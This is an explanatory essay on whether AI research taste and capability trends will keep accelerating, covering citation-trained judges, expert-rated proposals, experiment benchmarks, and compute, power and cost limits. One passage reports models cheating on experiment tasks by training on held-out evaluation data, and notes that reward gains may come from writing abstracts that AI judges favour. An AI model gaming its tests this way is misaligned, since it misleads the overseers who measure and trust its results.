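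A good idea can also score badly at first. Patel himself stressed this in his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, noting that Copernicus's system of circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. Training that rewarded accuracy would have steered a model back to Ptolemy's system. Similarly, simpler methods beat neural networks on many tests before 2012.

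### Citations as the reward

Citations are the most easily collected record of which research turned out to matter. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train two kinds of model, a judge and an idea generator.

The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair were from the same field and of similar age, but one had clearly more citations. The judge read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked one paper. It received a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper and 0 for picking the other. In testing, the judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

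Training raised the accuracy of a mid-sized open model from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also did well at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. Training still helped when pairs were matched for author and institution, so the model had learned more than which authors and institutions are prestigious. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without the special training, so training on 700,000 pairs put the smaller model only about one point ahead of a strong general one.

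The idea generator read a highly cited paper and proposed a follow-up. For each paper it wrote a group of G ideas, the trained judge compared every idea with every other, and the reward for idea i was its share of wins:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the other ideas in the group. Scoring by comparison means the judge doesn't have to rate how good an idea is in absolute terms.

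After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. They won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. Those same three models judged both sets of comparisons by majority vote. Tong and colleagues list among their limitations that no human expert compared the ideas and nobody carried them out.

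They also ran a comparison that weakens the result. They trained a second generator using an ordinary model, never trained on citations, as the judge, and its ideas beat the untrained version's 73% of the time. Most of the gain over an even split therefore didn't depend on citations. Some of it may come from learning to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

A smaller test, TastyBench, gave a much less encouraging answer about whether models can predict citations. It asked for a prediction of citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations:

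V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the number of citations up to time t. Its makers took 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by citations per month over the first 15 months. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the makers turned their choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at it, whatever the prompt. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real one only when it could read the full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

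The two findings are compatible. Abstracts usually report how well a method worked, so the judge that Tong and colleagues trained was often given the results of the finished work it compared. TastyBench hid the results and chose papers from one narrow field, all with at least 20 citations. That is closer to what a researcher faces when deciding what to do next, although 38 papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

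Citations are also a slow reward. TastyBench allowed 15 months for them to accumulate. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon grows about eighteenfold in that time, and the research questions change with it. Citations also follow fashion and miss the many results that AI companies never publish. A model trained to maximise them would learn to predict what will excite academics, which is useful but not the same as predicting what works.

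### Expert opinion as the reward

Asking experts takes less time than waiting for citations. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, presents a benchmark built from experts' ratings of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. For each prompt, four of the ten rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

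The researchers' first opinions agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements they were strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

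The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were within the range of chance. Luck could explain even the 60%, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and the best of 19 random guessers would be expected to score about the same. But there is some evidence that Fable 5 has real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test. The models struggled partly because they favoured the proposal that answered the prompt most directly, although they were instructed not to. Instruction-following may encourage this habit. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt.

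Rating and discussion took each researcher two and a half hours for every five prompts. The total was 90 hours, or about an hour of expert time for each pair in the benchmark. At that rate, one person would need about 360 years to produce a dataset as large as the one built from citations.

More fundamentally, such a reward trains a model to agree with experts. The model could still outperform an individual expert, because it learns from many people whose individual errors partly cancel out. But it cannot learn from this reward when the experts are collectively wrong, which is when superhuman judgement would be most valuable.

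Judging the next step in a project already under way may be easier than judging proposals in the abstract. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes a measurement by Anthropic on real research sessions. Evaluators preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and the one proposed by Claude Mythos in 60%. If the account is right, models now match Anthropic's researchers on this kind of choice, although evaluators' preferences don't show whether the models' steps would produce better results.

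### Small experiments as the reward

An experiment can prove experts wrong, so rewards based on experimental results don't limit a model to human-level judgement. The TasteVal benchmark of October 2026 (distinct from TASTE) is the best test so far of how well models choose experiments.

Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as curating training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the model gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, within 120 hours of real time.

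Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They worked under the same limits, with the same coding agent but no AI help in planning experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = baseline's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

with both taken at the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

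Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. For the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model as an illustration, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

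Another of their measures shows no such acceleration. It compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's, ignoring how much computing the model used. By this measure, progress has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because research on a fixed problem tends to slow down. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a small improvement, a model with slightly better ideas can pass the expert's final score at the halfway point, for a multiplier of 2, and still finish only a little ahead.

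TasteVal nevertheless provides evidence that citations and expert ratings can't. The models chose experiments before anyone knew the outcomes, and the outcomes then showed who had chosen better. TasteVal is weaker evidence about the first part of taste, because its tasks specify the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback. It also tests finished models, so it can't show whether their judgement came from reinforcement learning on research bets or from other training.

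Using the results of small experiments as a training reward has two known problems. First, models may cheat, for example by training on data reserved for checking their work. This was the most common violation that Jaffe and Sherburn found, though they found none in the final submissions of the newest models. Second, a method that helps a small model in a 40-hour run may not help a large one, and this problem is harder to fix.

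### How many bets a budget buys

The obvious remedy is to score bets by the results of large training runs, since those results are what a company cares about, but no one can afford many such runs.

The table assumes an invented budget of 4 million H100 hours, which keeps 10,000 chips busy for about 17 days. A small experiment uses 40 H100 hours, as in TasteVal, and a large one uses 400,000. To train a model on such bets, a company would probably want several proposals for each research question, so that it can reward the better ones. The table assumes eight per question. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in measuring the success rate, if a fifth of bets succeed.

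| Size of experiment | Scored bets | Research questions covered | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100 hours | 100,000 | 12,500 | 0.13 percentage points |
| 400,000 H100 hours | 10 | 1 | 13 percentage points |

The standard error of a measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of bets. With ten large runs, the company couldn't distinguish a model that picks winners 20% of the time from one that picks them 40% of the time, let alone train either model. A hundred thousand small runs would be plenty for both measuring and training, provided that results from small runs carry over to large ones.

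How well they carry over sets a limit on what the small runs can teach. Let q be the chance that a small experiment ranks two ideas in the same order as a large one, and a the model's accuracy in predicting the small result. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's accuracy about the large result is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If small experiments agree with large ones 70% of the time, a model that predicts the small ones with 90% accuracy is right about the large ones 66% of the time. Perfect prediction of the small ones would raise this to 70%, and more small experiments could not raise it further.

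There are reasons to be more hopeful about this. Researchers already test an idea at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows or shrinks, and a model could learn to interpret those results too. Large companies also have records of past runs, including unpublished failures. And 70% could still be superhuman if the best people manage 60%. But the company still has to measure q, which it can only do with large runs. The supply of computing for experiments is a separate constraint.

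### Whole research projects

The rewards so far apply to single choices. Researchers also have to decide when an answer is good enough and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used "shadow evaluations" to test whether agents can make these decisions. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

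They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables was built on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

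The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their opening ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that the ideas resembled their own first approaches. The problems came later, when the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results, and dropped them within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

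Criticism did not help either. The agents had access to AI reviewers, and the internal one never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the project.

Kirgis and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research that AI agents can't yet avoid producing, companies could use the reviews as a reward, as in the chain of judges, and progress might be quick. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To find out whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad, somebody would have to give them good ones too.

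Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The work was so poor that this probably did not change the verdict. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Neither test covers Claude Opus 5.5, the model that did best on TasteVal, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

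*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions. When an agent picks its own question, it is also hard to tell whether the idea or the execution is at fault. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a new benchmark, separates the two by having a published paper's author supply the direction and the grading criteria, so it tests execution more cleanly but does not test the choice of direction.

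This is consistent with OpenAI's report that people remain central to its research loop, even though agents now complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Agents do well when they get feedback on whether they are making progress. They received a score after every experiment in TasteVal, but in the shadow evaluations they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

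Reinforcement learning could in principle teach that too, but it would be slow because each project yields only one grade, after six days. That grade also comes from the experts whose judgement the model is supposed to surpass.

### What superhuman judgement would look like

A model that can predict which proposal people will favour has learned their preferences. To show that its judgement is superhuman, evaluators would have to find that it is usually right when it disagrees with leading researchers. Cases where they agree can't show whose judgement is better, because both get the same result.

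A convincing test would have a model and a group of strong researchers choose between the same research directions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Whenever they disagreed, independent teams would carry out both choices with equal resources. The directions would have to include real choices about which problem to work on, and the final experiments would have to be larger than any the model had trained on.

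If the model won 60% of the disagreements, about 100 disagreements would put the result two standard errors above an even split. That means 200 experiments. At 40 H100 hours each, they would use 8,000 hours, which a university could pay for. At 400,000 hours each, they would use 80 million hours, twenty times the whole budget in the example above.

On small experiments, the TasteVal result comes close to passing. Opus 5.5 beat the best of a few qualified people on each task, as judged by outcomes, although the lower end of its interval is barely above parity. No published test has shown Opus 5.5 or any other model doing the same when choosing problems, or on experiments at the scale of a company's main training runs. On TASTE, where the choice is between whole proposals, the best model was still 17 points below the experts in mid-2026.

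AI companies could run part of the larger test without buying more computing power. They could train a model on their research records up to some date, show it the proposals their researchers were considering after that date, and ask it which large runs would succeed. They could then compare its predictions with any that the researchers wrote down at the time. The test could cover only ideas that were funded, so it would miss good ideas that the researchers rejected.

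## The case that costs and physical limits will flatten the curve

A model's judgement about large experiments is hard to train or test because few companies can pay for many of them. The same scarcity may limit the whole trend. For years, the leading companies have used more and more computing power to train models, try out ideas and let models work longer on each task. If capability rose because these inputs rose, its growth should slow when theirs does. People can make this argument without knowing how intelligent a machine can get, but they need to know how fast the inputs are growing and what will run short first. Alexander prefers this kind of knowledge to Lindy's law when somebody has it.

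### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia reports sales of its next generation of chips.

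Some of the early growth in AI computing capacity can happen only once. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could switch to AI chips without building a new industry. Once all the suitable production lines are making AI chips, further growth has to come from better chips and new factories.

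Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the more an AI lab invests in computing power, the longer it has to wait for it. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one, or a power plant, takes two to three. At $300 billion, the lab needs a new cutting-edge chip factory, which takes four to five years. If someone started building one now, it would produce its first chips around 2031.

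Suppose a lab wants to see each investment working before it makes one ten times larger. Its spending can grow 2.5-fold a year if each step takes two and a half years, but only 1.7-fold a year if each step takes four and a half.

Longer waits have not yet slowed the building of data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies planned today's sites years ago, so a shortage of new projects would take a while to show up in this figure.

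Electricity sets another limit. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. Suppose, for illustration, that demand was 30 gigawatts, that the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and that chips do 40% more work per watt each year. Demand would then grow about 1.8-fold a year and reach 500 gigawatts in 2031, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Growth would have to slow before then unless chip efficiency improved much faster. Large power projects take two to three years, so companies have to start building now to meet demand in 2029.

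### Money

Capital is already under strain. Epoch AI calculated in June that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on their savings to keep building.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the cost of acquiring a leading AI supercomputer had been doubling every 13 months. If total spending on AI infrastructure were $700 billion a year in mid-2026 and grew at that rate, it would pass $3 trillion, about a tenth of the American economy, around the end of 2028. Investors might pay that, but only if they expected enormous revenues.

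So far, revenue has grown faster than these costs. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Customers also seem to want the expensive models in particular. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

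Capital is the least fixed of the limits. Revenue that grows eightfold a year can support a lot of borrowing, but a year of disappointing revenue could end the expansion sooner than a shortage of chips or power would.

### Data and time

Companies trained the early language models on text that people had already written, and the supply of good text grows slowly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training sets would reach the size of the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can delay this by choosing better text, generating synthetic text or relying more on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and scores instead of text.

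Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. By 2025, improvements in data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, or about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 3.7, or about 1.25-fold a year, for improvements in the models. If filtering and cleaning text yield less in future, the larger source of these gains will shrink. But Patel and Han used runs of at most 10^19 operations, a millionth or less of what a frontier model uses, and tested the models on fairly easy questions.

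The time that large training runs take limits how quickly companies can learn from them. If a full-sized run takes three months, a company can complete at most four a year, one after another. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon doubles more than three times a year, so almost every run would have to produce a doubling by itself. In practice, companies get much of their progress from shorter rounds of reinforcement learning on an existing model, and they test many ideas in parallel on small models. The wait for full-sized runs matters most for ideas whose benefits appear only at that size.

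### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon H depends on effective training compute, which is the computing power C that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms:

H = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments. If E is the experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas, then

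dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional growth rate of A depends on E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, the rate of improvement falls towards zero.

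The last step is to add the two effects. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that doubling the training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. With their figure of 0.95 for λ/β, almost half of the benefit of growing compute comes through better algorithms. Since γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

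They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, as their theoretical model requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model's developers had split its compute between size and data.

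Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. If the levelling off in their data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

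The table applies the rule to the more recent figures, starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. The slowdown halves the growth rate of compute, which is also the size of the fall in the growth of chip sales between 2023 and 2024. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 51% of the logarithm of 6.)

| Target | Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Slowdown from the end of 2028 | Slowdown now |
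|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.6 months | Summer 2027 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working month | 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 100 working months | 3.6 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 100 working months | 7 months | Late 2031 | Late 2034 | Early 2037 |

A slowdown around 2029 would come too late to affect the first target but would matter for the second, especially if the trend returns to its old pace before then. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post about METR's metric, advises against extending the trend lines much past one working month, because compute growth may slow around 2030, while AI systems will probably be speeding up research by then, which would have the opposite effect.

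### The slowdown that did not show up

Growth in chip sales halved around the beginning of 2024. If the leading labs' research compute had followed sales, the model implies that the capability curves should have flattened soon after, but they got steeper. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October of that year. The time horizon reached one working week in autumn 2026. If it had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would have reached one working week in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on the version of METR's tasks.

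Sceptics can still defend the model. The leading labs may have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole, and the acceleration may have been a single jump. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* in 2025 suggested that labs were rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning until it matched their spending on the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Growth would then return to its old rate, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

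This explains well why progress might speed up without a faster supply of chips. But the reader thought the catching up was almost complete in 2025, and the doubling time reported in November 2026 was still 3.6 months. Either labs have found further one-off gains or something more lasting has changed.

### What longer horizons cost

Part of the rise in time horizons may come from spending more on each task. METR's headline figures show the best performance an agent can reach, so METR gives each agent a generous budget and lets it run until more spending no longer helps. The figures therefore don't show whether anyone would pay for the work.

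The price of an attempt depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it reads and writes. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that models have become about 4,000 times larger since GPT-2 and generate around 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Greater efficiency has offset some of the added cost, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

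Ord asks how the hourly cost of AI agents is changing, where hours are measured by how long a task would take a person. If the tasks agents can complete become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than task length, frontier agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

He used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results to find each agent's lowest hourly cost. These ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The agents were much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

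An agent working at its 50% horizon also fails half the time. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure agents, includes the cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

By Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs $240 per attempt at a two-hour task. Half of the attempts succeed, so each success costs $480, twice what a human engineer charges. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that checking the work costs nothing and that retrying helps, but on some tasks retrying never helps.

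Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord considers this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in spending. He compares the leading agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical. He acknowledges that the data covered few models, that he read the numbers off a chart, and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, which might be several times lower.

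More spending can't be the whole explanation. METR's survey cites McFadyen and others, who found that new generations of models improved mainly by completing tasks that older ones could not, and by doing so more reliably. Giving GPT-4 a thousand times the budget would not have made it as capable as GPT-5. But newer models do make better use of large budgets. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they spend far more on a task than they ever did in training. The time horizon of such a model depends on how much it spends, so a single figure is incomplete without that amount.

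METR (2026) defines an AI agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. With a larger budget, hiring a person is the better choice. METR tried to measure this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but the expenditure horizons across all the models ranged from zero to only $3,000.

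Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful. Making the tokens free would have saved less than a third of the money. For an AI company, the cost of automated research may therefore depend more on experiment compute than on the price of running the agents.

One good answer to the argument from cost is that a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, even while the best available ability gets more expensive. If the price of the same ability falls threefold a year, an agent that costs twice as much as a person will cost the same as a person in about eight months. High costs then delay the use of a capability without stopping it, although the delay grows if each new generation starts out more expensive relative to a person.

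The other answer is that research is worth more than ordinary software work. A researcher on $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour, four times the wage in Ord's comparison, and a training method that saves a company billions is worth more than that researcher's salary. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader makes a similar point to him, citing OpenAI's claim that the value of better models is rising exponentially along with their cost. Automated research only needs to be affordable to a few very rich companies, which is much easier than making it cheap enough for everyone.

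### The pace of organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. A hospital that buys a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

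The three of them expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, though their argument is often mistaken for a prediction that the capability curves will flatten. A model could have a time horizon of a year while most offices still used it only to draft emails. Even if they are right about the economy, the curve would still reach automated research on schedule.

The two claims are connected in two ways. Slow adoption would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. AI companies, like other organisations, could also be slow to reorganise their own research around agents. But they build the tools, employ people who like using them and need no outside permission to adopt them, so institutional habits should slow them less than almost any other organisation.

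### More capability without larger training runs

The best reply to the argument from physical limits comes from figures that AI companies used to keep secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped describe the scaling laws in 2020, so he is well placed to judge what compute can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

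His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated these amounts, and that some of the models took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news article, also reports his prediction that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

Kaplan also compared Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, with pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

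| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss by a clear margin but scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, the AECI rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the loss barely moved. Forecasting capability from the size of the first training stage would have missed most of the progress of those years.

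These numbers refute a simple version of the physical case, in which capability stalls as soon as companies can't afford a larger training run. They are weaker evidence against a version that counts all uses of compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute that pretraining loss doesn't reflect, and o1 and o3 use still more when they reason at length before answering. A total for one model's training also leaves out the many experiments from which its developers learned to train it so cheaply. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

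### Whether better algorithms need more compute

If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, a shortage of chips could slow it even while the final training runs stay small. Whitfill and colleagues model this by treating experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. Extra researchers, human or AI, then make no difference, so the model rules out by construction a runaway improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips. They admit that this assumption is contestable. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and a company with capable AI researchers could increase its research labour much faster.

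Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from ryan_greenblatt that gives both inputs a large role:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective amount of research labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1. If compute quadruples too, progress speeds up by a factor of four. Under this formula, a shortage of compute slows research but doesn't stop it, and a company that lost half its research compute could make up for it with 1.8 times as much labour.

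METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is partly an effect of growing compute and would weaken if that growth slowed. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published report.

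Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because some improvements help mainly large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more compute, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing.

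There is some evidence that gains from better algorithms depend partly on scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from the NanoGPT contest that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year for frontier models, with a wide interval from 2 to 37. The higher figure also includes better data and reinforcement learning, so scale can't explain the whole gap. But Gundlach also reports experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023 in which the gains from new algorithms grew as models used more compute.

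Davidson accepts that this counts against rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably measure a new algorithm's benefit every few months, at their current scale, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. He is guessing at how companies do this, and asks them to publish the measurements that would settle it.

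## The case that benchmark charts cannot carry the forecast

People who extend the capability curves and people who expect costs to flatten them use the same benchmark charts. Other critics think the charts are weak evidence for either side. Some object to the scale on the vertical axis, and others to the gap between test tasks and the work people do in a research lab.

### A ruler without equal units

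On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Critics argue that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. If they are right, whether a trend looks exponential, linear or flattening depends as much on the choice of measure as on the capability being measured.

GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 score 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65 on the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the two steps are nearly equal. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts these scores into time horizons of about 4 minutes, 23 minutes and three hours, which makes the second step eight times as large as the first. Over several years, progress across the same models follows a straight line when measured by the index and an exponential when measured by time horizon.

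A third possible scale is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. This share rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the time horizon, so the progress that METR's chart shows as exponential can also be shown as a test score rising a few points at a time.

Treating minutes as a quantity of capability gives strange results. METR's corrected figures put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. By that measure, this one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the update was 1.3, after about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which sounds more reasonable. But that is the only reason to prefer doublings here, and critics argue that no better one is available.

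The index has the same problem. Its units are equal because its formula assumes that one particular curve relates capability to scores on every benchmark. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, though it would mostly leave them in the same order.

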